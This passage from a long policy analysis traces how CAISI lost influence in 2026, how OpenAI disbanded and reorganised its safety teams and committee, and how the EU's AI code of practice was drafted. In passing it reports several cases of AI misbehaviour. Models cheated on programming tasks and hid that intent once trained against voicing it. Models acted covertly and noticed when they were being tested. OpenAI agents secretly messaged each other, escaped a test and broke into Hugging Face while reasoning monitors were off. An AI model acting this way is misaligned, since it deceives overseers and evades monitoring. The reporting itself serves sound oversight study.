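The order doesn't mention CAISI. The leading agencies must consult several White House officials and the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. The commerce secretary was added to the consultation only after the May draft. Once the process exists, the NSA director decides which models are covered, after consulting another list of officials that includes nobody from Commerce.

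CAISI already had agreements to test the main developers' models before release, and CSIS describes the order as largely an extension of that practice to more agencies. The order did extend access in this way, but it also meant that CAISI, the agency with the most experience of such testing, no longer led it. The new process covers only hacking, so CAISI's work on biological and chemical weapons continued under the older agreements, without comparable backing from the president.

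### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* connects the instruction to a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much the public would see.

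The administration has a reasonable argument for some secrecy. A detailed account of how a model breaks into a browser could help criminals do the same, and China would learn from a table of scores which American models are most worth stealing. According to the order, advanced AI raises security questions that need coordinated action across agencies. Nguyen, a former national security official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes a related argument for involving the security agencies. He thinks AI companies see catastrophe everywhere without the experience to judge which risks matter, while security officials lack the technical depth to recognise which threats are new. Testing models together might help each group make up for what it lacks.

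This argument supports keeping dangerous details secret, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold every conclusion, since officials can report that a model is dangerous without explaining how to misuse it. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, argued for openness in a letter of 26 June. He agreed with the administration about protecting critical systems and praised the NSA, but asked the administration to let CAISI publish where possible, because outside researchers build on its findings and businesses use them to avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). He addressed the letter to two White House officials and only copied Lutnick, which suggests he knew the White House was making the decisions.

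The halt was partial, though news reports often make it sound complete. NIST lists assessments of at least three Chinese models after June: Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which the center tested with AISI in July. The two institutes reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. None of these assessments covered an American model.

Reports on Chinese models also became narrower. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 had directed CAISI to study whether such models repeat Communist Party positions and censor answers, and to publish its evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in August that the center had stopped publishing these findings. If so, the instruction cut back work that the president had requested, and national security is a weak reason for it, because an account of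 Chinese censorship gives nothing useful to a hacker.

### Who decided about Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In June the Commerce Department used its export powers to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The government also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. These were the first major American decisions about whether people could use particular models, and a government testing center would seem an obvious source of advice on them.

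CAISI apparently tested the Anthropic model days before the company took it offline, and Fall received a briefing on the model's abilities. But Transformer describes the restriction as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to Trump, including Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, the investor and former White House AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Lutnick seems to have had less influence, although his department formally made the decision. *Politico* named seven officials who discussed the first response, and none worked for CAISI. Fall met Anthropic for technical talks the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles then pressed Commerce to work with the company to restore access.

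Fall's findings may still have reached the discussion through Lutnick, who was one of the seven. Test results can also influence what a political argument is about without deciding its outcome. Even so, the center at most supplied facts to people who acted for other reasons.

A second sign of limited influence is that the technical documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with these models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is weaker evidence, because CAISI may have reported its findings privately or in classified form. Still, it would be surprising if a center with such good access had found many weaknesses and received no public credit for any of them.

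### Since July

Fall resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head and still held both jobs in November. An acting head who also runs a large standards agency has little time to argue for one small unit, and less standing to do so than someone the president has chosen for the post.

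The framework required by the June order was ready in August, but the White House had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and notes that outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments. The June order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, but if companies still feel they need approval, the government has gained a great deal of practical authority, and CAISI's role in using it is unclear.

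The center changed its name again that autumn, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name means very little for its remit. The whole federal government was replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the president's preferred term (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

A less publicized change in October probably matters more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, said the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help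 manage the center about six months earlier, around the time the White House removed Burns. By November the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News, though they were still officially part of Commerce.

Critics fear that political staff will now soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that being nearer the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be right, and the June order partly supports the second view. It requires the NSA director to consult officials including Kratsios and Cairncross before deciding which models are covered. The center's new managers could therefore bring its findings into that decision, which its leaders could not count on Lutnick to do.

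Publication has partly recovered too, at least for guidance. In October the center, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents act outside their control. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that bypass its operator's limits. Under these practices, companies should monitor for such behaviour, shut it down, check their containment before restarting the agent, notify the government and share information with the public.

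The 2025 remit's emphasis on "demonstrable risks" looked likely to exclude loss of control, which was then mostly a prediction. That risk was demonstrated in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Loss of control, an old subject of the safety institute, thus came back within the remit without any change to its wording.

A month later the center asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra help that AI gives people with a task (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Comments are open until 22 February 2027. So the staff are still doing serious technical work, and some of it is public. But guidance covers how companies can test a model, not whether a particular model is safe to release.

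### The international network

The American institute had also organised its counterparts abroad. In November 2024 the Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, with members including Britain, Japan, Canada and the European Commission. In late 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The new name omits "safety", which the British and American institutes had already removed from theirs. The network has since published shared practices and open questions on measuring AI systems, according to NIST. Technical cooperation survived, but a body that presents itself as a scientific network is less likely to tell governments how to act on its results. The joint test of Kimi K3 suggests that the close British and American partnership survived as well, though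 Washington's restrictions on AISI in September made it less equal.

### Why the center lost its say

Trump's election best explains why the institute's remit changed in 2025. He revoked the executive order on his first day in office, and his commerce secretary rewrote the remit less than five months later. The institute stayed in NIST throughout, so there was no handoff to cause the change. Like the narrowing of AISI's remit, this was coalitional drift.

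The election does not explain the events of 2026 nearly as well, because Trump was president and Lutnick was commerce secretary both when the center's access grew in May and when the White House restricted its publications in June. Interest in AI safety was rising sharply, so a loss of interest cannot be the reason either. The center seems to have lost influence partly because its subject had become important. Mythos had made AI hacking a worry for the Treasury, the intelligence agencies and the president's chief of staff, who had far more power than a small office at NIST and their own ideas about what to do.

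A team can be shut out of the meetings where everyone is discussing its work. Ocasio's account of attention fits this possibility better than the usual worry about handoffs, which doesn't cover it.

Weak legal authority made it easy for the White House to remove a CAISI director in four days and restrict publication by instruction. Nobody in the government or the companies has to act on CAISI's findings, as Transformer points out, and no statute sets out its duties, though bills in Congress would change that. But weak authority did not determine what would happen to the center. Its legal authority was just as weak under Biden, and the UK's AISI has no power to compel companies either, yet AISI's findings appear in companies' documents and its directors' warnings reach the prime minister.

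More legal power might not have helped the center much in June. The Commerce Department had the power to restrict Anthropic's models, but people with access to the president largely decided how to use it. A statute could have protected the center's right to publish and made its director harder to dismiss, but it could not have made Bessent or Wiles ask for the center's advice.

Some lawmakers instead blame the center's parent department, Commerce. Transformer reports that they have discussed moving the center to the Energy, War or State Department, because Commerce exists mainly to promote economic growth, which could conflict with finding faults in American companies' products. Biber's work on agencies with competing missions suggests that this arrangement would cause trouble. The center's duty to oppose foreign regulation is probably an example, since it gave a testing body a trade ministry's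 task.

The events of 2026 otherwise give this explanation little support. Commerce announced the agreements that widened testing, and it restricted two valuable American products. The White House gave the instruction to stop publishing and removed Burns. Bessent and Wiles, who don't work for Commerce, pressed for Anthropic's access to be restored. NIST also seems to have suited the technical work, as Biber's reasoning would suggest.

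Commerce's low standing in security matters looks like a bigger problem than its interest in growth. The May draft of the order did not include the commerce secretary among those to be consulted. The October move, which gave three of the center's officials new managers, offers a way to check this. If distance from the White House was the main obstacle, the center's findings should begin to affect which models the government restricts or delays. The move will make little difference if Trump's advisers simply prefer to listen to other people.

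## Compute, staff and leadership: OpenAI's safety teams after they were closed

A safety team inside an AI company can examine an unreleased model without a law granting it access, because it works for the model's owner. But the owner can also quickly reassign the whole team, without an election or a public announcement. Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI closed three teams concerned with the long-term effects of AI. In 2024 it also made a new safety committee permanent and gave it more power. Sam Altman was chief executive throughout, so a change of chief executive can't explain why OpenAI strengthened the committee but closed the teams.

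### What a company safety team needs

Much of the research consists of experiments on models. To test whether a training method stops a model from deceiving people, researchers have to train the model, often several times with small variations. This takes large numbers of GPUs, the specialised chips that also train and run the company's products, so safety experiments compete with products for computing power ("compute").

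The team also needs researchers and access to models still in development. The researchers could usually earn as much by making models more capable. Access to unfinished models is the main reason to do safety work inside a company, because outsiders often see a model only when it is nearly finished.

Finally, the team needs a senior sponsor who attends the meetings where executives allocate chips and can win an argument there. The loss of this sponsor is harder for outsiders to notice than the loss of anything else the team needs.

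### Superalignment and the 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years. The team was effectively a task force, since it had one task and a target date. Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. Most of the existing alignment team joined them, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), which put most of OpenAI's alignment research in one team.

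Companies then relied heavily on people's ratings of a model's answers to align it. The team expected this to fail once models did work that people couldn't judge. It planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up the research. That required three kinds of work:

1. Find a training method that still works when people can't check the answers, for example by having AI systems help to evaluate other AI systems.
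2. Check the trained model by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings.
3. Test those checks by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks catch them.

For this work, OpenAI promised in July 2023 "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that one person familiar with the team said nobody ever explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

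The words "to date" also meant that the 20% was calculated from a fixed amount of compute. If that amount was 100 units and the company's capacity later grew to 1,000, the pledged 20 units would be just 2% of the new total. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) describes the pledge as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources. That is an easy way to read it, but it makes the pledge sound much larger than it was.

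The announcement also did not clearly give all of this computing power to the new team. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but dedicated the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, which it expected many teams to work on. OpenAI could therefore have counted other teams' work towards the total, though it has not publicly shown that it did.

### The shortage came before the closure

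Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. On the least generous reading of OpenAI's promise, most of that computing power would have come in the fourth year. OpenAI had therefore not yet broken the promise when it closed the team ten months later, but a promise with that schedule is of little use to researchers who need chips now.

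The team instead drew on the company's ordinary computing budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between reviews, but Kahn's sources said executives routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. One source said the shortage had stopped the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. After resigning, Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

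The sources disagreed about when the team's chip shortages became a problem. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, voted to fire Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days and Sutskever left the board. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough standing to win arguments over chips. Five sources said the shortages got worse after this, but another said they had been a problem from the beginning.

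On either account, the compute shortage began months before OpenAI closed the team, so absorption can't have caused it. Superalignment is probably the most famous example of a company folding a focused safety team into a larger organisation, but the best-documented harm happened while the team was still separate. Having only one task protected the researchers' time, as the multitask model would predict, but executives still divided the chips between safety and everything else.

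ChatGPT had created enormous demand and chips were scarce across the industry, which may explain some of the refusals. OpenAI's other research teams were probably refused computing power too, but without their figures we can't tell whether executives treated Superalignment unusually badly. Superalignment had been publicly promised computing power, but the promise seems to have made very little difference.

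OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Leike had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time". The company then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs at OpenAI.

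Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that the company needed rigorous testing, "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on controlling far more powerful ones. If so, the range of risks being studied narrowed because the company's leaders preferred a different kind of research, a change they could have ordered without closing the team.

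### Where the people and the research went

Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to lead similar research, and Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. John Schulman, another OpenAI cofounder, took over its alignment research. He left for Anthropic in August 2024, less than three months later. He said publicly that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research, and that OpenAI's leaders were committed to investing in it.

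Others left more quietly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and only about 16 remained by August. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo described the losses as people "individually giving up". His count includes departures before Superalignment closed, including his own, so it doesn't measure how many people left because of the closure.

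The research continued. In December 2023 the Superalignment team had published its main experiment, in which a weak model supervised a much stronger one. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at about the level of GPT-2, and it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. GPT-4 did better than the model supervising it, which gave some hope that people might one day supervise systems smarter than themselves. The paper's first author, Collin Burns, later moved to Anthropic and was the director whom the White House removed from CAISI after four days.

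Two of his co-authors, Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, stayed at OpenAI and worked on a closely related problem. In March 2025 they and their colleagues used a weaker model to read a stronger model's written reasoning and catch it cheating on programming tasks. This worked well until they trained the stronger model not to express thoughts of cheating. It then often kept cheating but no longer wrote down its intention to do so. The researchers warned developers against training models this way, because they would lose a valuable way to spot misbehaviour.

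In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, published the results of an attempt to train models not to act covertly against their instructions. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests. The trained models also got better at detecting when they were being tested, which may account for some of the improvement.

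By 2026 OpenAI's researchers were studying why the reasoning of its newest models had become harder to monitor, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026), an open letter by three of the company's former safety researchers. In November 2026 the company released Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company contains models during research and monitors them once its own staff start to use them.

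All this is substantial alignment research, and some of it continues Superalignment's work. It mostly concerns existing models, as Altman and Brockman had wanted. That is less of a retreat than it would have been in 2023, because the models are now much more capable. But the team's original goal was a solution by July 2027. In September 2026, Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

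| What the team needed | While Superalignment was separate | After OpenAI absorbed it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Far below 20% of the July 2023 total; executives routinely refused requests for more | OpenAI has published no figure |
| Researchers | About 25 at the closure | Dispersed within the company; several left; about 200 people worked on all kinds of safety by May 2026 |
| Senior sponsor | Sutskever, until November 2023 | Schulman for under three months; by July 2026, a vice president responsible for both research and safety |
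| Unreleased models | Access from inside the company | Access seems to have continued, since safety staff helped to investigate a 2026 incident that involved unreleased models |

Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's nonprofit board, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that about 200 people work on safety at the company. The figure covers people who build guardrails, write rules for models' behaviour and investigate misuse, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a report from the trial. Kolter added that other teams were doing some of the closed teams' research. OpenAI may well have more safety staff than in 2023, but we can't calculate the growth by subtracting Superalignment's 25 staff from the 200, because Superalignment did only one part of the work that the larger figure covers.

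### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Its head, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI split up the team. The economists moved under the company's new chief economist, the other staff joined various teams, and a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam took over some projects. The Obsolete Newsletter published Brundage's farewell message.

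Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, though he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He was less critical than Leike in explaining why he was leaving. He wanted more independence, found the company's limits on publishing too tight and had already told executives and the board much of what he thought they should do. OpenAI offered to support his new work but gave little public explanation for closing the team.

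An advisory team needs few chips, so this team's main assets were its members' knowledge and its head's access to executives. Both became harder to keep after Brundage left. Rosie Campbell, a team member, left the following month after deciding she could pursue OpenAI's mission more effectively elsewhere. Testifying in the Musk case in May 2026, she said the company needed to follow its safety procedures even for models that posed little danger, to set a precedent for more powerful ones. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she also conceded that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI (TechCrunch, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, 2026).

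OpenAI closed Mission Alignment in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams. Achiam became "chief futurist", with the job of studying how AI will change the world. A spokesperson attributed the closure to routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company.

Closing the mission alignment team was probably less harmful to safety than the team's name suggested. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* (2026) describes the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. A separate Alignment team did technical research and stayed open. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026) confuses the two teams and calls Achiam the former head of the Alignment team, which would make this closure a repeat of the Superalignment team's.

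A more serious question is what happened to the projects that Mission Alignment took over from Brundage in October 2024. Sixteen months later, they needed to be reassigned again. OpenAI hasn't said who has them now, or whether anyone does. Every transfer lets a new manager decide that a project isn't worth continuing, and work that has lost its original sponsor is easy to drop.

### The merger of 2026

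In July 2026, for the second time in less than two years, OpenAI placed safety under a research lead. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that the safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run the safety systems group for two years, left the company, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head.

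The *Financial Times* reported the next month that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI denied it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) gives both accounts. As with the White House pandemic directorate, the two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether the team has closed. Different senior researchers now handle different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and OpenAI says they all report to Jain. The risk is that nobody below Jain is responsible for comparing the dangers or noticing one that none of the researchers covers.

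On 21 July, between the merger and the reported closure, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reorganisation is a poor explanation for the break-in. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has criticised OpenAI's corporate restructuring, reports that agents meant to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages since 12 May, when Heidecke was still in his job and the Preparedness team still existed. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running on the tests concerned. The dedicated team did not prevent this failure, though its absence could still make another more likely.

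### Microsoft and Meta in 2023

Two larger companies had closed safety teams before OpenAI did, though these teams worked more on fairness and present-day harms than on superintelligence. Microsoft's ethics and society team helped designers apply the company's AI principles to its products. It had about 30 members in 2020. Microsoft moved most of them elsewhere in October 2022 and laid off the last seven in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts.

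Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes its internal rules. In 2024 it reported that more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, up from 350 a year earlier, and that over half did so full-time. Total effort may therefore have grown after the closure, although Microsoft decided whom to count. We also can't tell from these numbers whether anyone took over the team's job of turning written rules into product changes.

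Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and sent most of its members to the group that builds generative AI products. The reorganisation did not end Meta's safety work, and a month later the company released free tools for filtering dangerous requests and answers. But in August 2025 Reuters revealed internal guidelines that had allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Its legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the guidelines, as had its chief ethicist, so neither spreading responsibility across departments nor having a senior ethics post had stopped a bad rule. It is unclear whether the old team would have objected.

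### Apart from the researchers or among them

Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Salib made a stronger argument from the resignations. He reasoned that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work on AI safety, so people who feared a catastrophe would leave only if the company had clearly abandoned its commitment to the work. He also pointed out that Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to prestigious jobs making models more capable, so they had no need to exaggerate the danger to protect their careers.

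The resignations are good evidence that two well-informed people had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders. They are weaker evidence that safety work there had ended, because both men could do that work elsewhere. Leike's new employer had advanced models and a large safety staff. Salib's argument also fits badly with Schulman's account that OpenAI still supported alignment research, though Schulman was leaving on good terms and had reasons to be polite.

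The argument for absorbing safety teams is that safety researchers should work with the people who make the important choices about a model. Several AI safety experts told The Information soon after the closure that separating Superalignment from the rest of research might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it encouraged an us-versus-them attitude. The 2025 studies give this some support, because the researchers needed the company's newest reasoning models and had to change how those models were trained, which is easier for people who work alongside the trainers.

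But people in that position also need to be able to disagree with their colleagues. In October 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who wrote the open letter. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator, during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The three denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the company's norms at the time when working with outsiders. They warned that former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside experts. This is one side of an employment dispute, and the three may be wrong about why they were fired. Still, unclear rules can make people cautious whatever the reason for a dismissal, and a researcher placed in a product or capability team has fewer allies than one in a safety team of 25.

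The record at OpenAI doesn't settle whether separation or integration works better. Superalignment was a separate team and didn't get enough chips, while its former members did useful work after the company absorbed them. Sutskever's loss of standing explains more than either arrangement does. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortages worsened after he lost it, although the team's place in the company hadn't changed. One source said the shortages began earlier, which suggests that his support hadn't been enough even when he was powerful.

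### The committee that stayed

Less than two weeks after OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, its board set up a Safety and Security Committee. Altman led it with three other directors, and its first task was a 90-day review of safeguards, according to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024). Critics had good reason to doubt that a chief executive would restrain his own company.

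In September 2024, after the review, Altman left the committee and Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) made it a permanent oversight committee and gave it the power, along with the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee had already reviewed the safety tests of o1, a new reasoning model. Only the review had a deadline, so this was not purely a case of a temporary body becoming permanent. But the committee kept its purpose, as Britain's taskforce did when it became permanent in 2023, and it also gained authority, which the taskforce did not.

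OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gained more power in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Under the agreements, the committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company and can require measures to reduce risk, including halting a release. On safety and security questions, the company's own directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. OpenAI could close its Superalignment team by telling 25 people, but it would have to answer to both state governments if it weakened the committee.

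There is some evidence that the committee has used its power. Kolter testified under oath in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a model's delay, that its requests for more information had held up a release on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. A delayed release is one of the clearest signs of a safety body's influence, but the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it hasn't yet asked them to give up much.

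The committee has a wide range of subjects to cover and little time. Kolter told the Associated Press that its work ranged from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health (Fortune, 2025). At the time, it had four members, all part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee therefore relies heavily on what OpenAI's managers tell it and on the work of the safety teams that those managers keep reorganising.

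The Hugging Face incident exposed another gap, because the agents escaped during internal tests, before there was any release for the committee to delay. The committee's remit includes model development, but OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI did say the committee would oversee the investigation.

The committee's next major decision followed within weeks. OpenAI had classed its new model, Astra, as having critical hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety framework. The company had planned to set out safeguards for such models before building one, but according to Not For Private Gain it was still working them out in August. It released Astra in early September. According to CNMO's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report, the committee had the final say on the release. By then, OpenAI had slowed some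 of its training and promised new safeguards, so the approval may have been reasonable, but the committee's reasons are not public.

A few days later Paul Christiano joined the committee. While at OpenAI he had helped develop the standard method of training models on human ratings, and he later worked on AI safety at the American institute that became CAISI. His arrival gave the committee a specialist in the problem that Superalignment had tried to solve, but not a research team.

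### What outsiders cannot see

OpenAI doesn't publish how much computing power safety research gets, how many of the 200 safety staff work on long-term dangers or how often executives refuse their requests. It also hasn't published the document that sets out the committee's authority. Most of what the public knows about the 20% pledge comes from people who spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. They had good access to the facts, but contented colleagues had much less reason to speak to reporters.

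In September 2026 Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee level" access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced that Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce would begin work inside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than what Altman promised. The four groups will examine the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring. The announced subjects do not include how OpenAI divides chips between safety and products, so outsiders would still struggle to tell whether the company was keeping any new pledge like the one it made in 2023.

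## Draft rules: from temporary expert groups to the EU AI Office and standards committees

A temporary group sometimes hands over a text instead of a team. Its members return to their regular jobs, and other people decide whether to accept the text, how to interpret its vaguer phrases and what happens to companies that ignore it.

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to risk, relies heavily on texts written by outsiders. For the most capable models, 13 independent experts wrote a code of practice in under ten months. For AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and medical devices, a committee with hundreds of members is writing technical standards. The committee had produced one standard by October 2026, more than three years after the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked for them.

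### How thirteen experts wrote the code

The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also assess and reduce that risk, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. Legislators left the details, including how much testing is enough and who should do it, to a code of practice.

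The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting in four working groups, which started in autumn 2024. One covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered assessing systemic risk, reducing it by technical means and managing it within companies. Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, chaired the group on technical measures. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The stakeholders, who included AI companies, academics and civil society groups, could comment on a draft but had no vote on it.

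The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). The final text came ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

The chairs then had no control over the code. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to assess whether the code was adequate, and the Commission could then formally adopt it, as LexBlog (2025) explains. The Commission and the Board both accepted it by 1 August without rewriting it. The Act would have let the Commission impose its own rules if the AI Office had found the code inadequate. The chairs knew this while they were writing, so the Commission probably had more influence on the wording before the handoff than after.

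Each company also had to decide whether to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

### Catastrophic risks and outside testers

The first draft listed six kinds of systemic risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation, large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. The final text requires companies to assess only the first four by name. Automated research moved to a list of abilities that can make other risks worse. Discrimination became optional in the March draft. Under the final text, companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they don't have to assess discrimination specifically.

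The code therefore still covered the most catastrophic risks but gave less weight to bias, much as the British and American governments did when they changed their institutes' remits in 2025. But the independent experts were still in charge when the code changed, so the AI Office's size and many other duties can't explain the change.

The requirement for outside evaluation came closer to being removed. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mentions earlier discussions about removing it, but the final text made it mandatory. The final requirement is a little narrower than the one in the March draft, under which outsiders would have assessed a model's systemic risk before release. They now evaluate only the model, whereas a risk assessment also covers such things as who might misuse it and how well the company protects it.

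According to the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can avoid outside evaluation by showing either that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied with the code or that it was unable to appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

The AI Office now decides what "qualified" means in the second exemption, so it could change what the requirement achieves without amending the code. In July 2026 it presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators would earn points for expertise and for financial and managerial independence from the company. If the office sets the bar very high, few evaluators will pass and more companies can claim that they couldn't find one. If it sets the bar low, companies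 can hire evaluators who are likely to favour them.

The same is true of the code's rules on resources. Signatories must give the people responsible for systemic risk appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. If this rule had applied to OpenAI in 2023, a regulator, and not only the company's executives, could have taken up the Superalignment team's shortage of chips. But the code does not quantify "appropriate". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, examines how to interpret this part of the code. It concentrates on a neighbouring measure, about which people in a company should own, monitor and check each risk, because it finds the need for clarification greatest there. What share of chips safety teams should get remains open.

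### Where the code landed

The Commission created the AI Office in early 2024 inside its directorate-general for digital policy, which also deals with telecoms, online platforms and research funding. One of the office's units works on AI safety, while others encourage companies and public services to use AI. The office is therefore a good example of the broad permanent body that people worry about.

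The AI Office has a stronger legal position than the British or American institute. The Act gives the Commission the duty to supervise general-purpose models, which it carries out through the office. The Commission can reorganise the office whenever it likes, but it can't drop the duty without new legislation.

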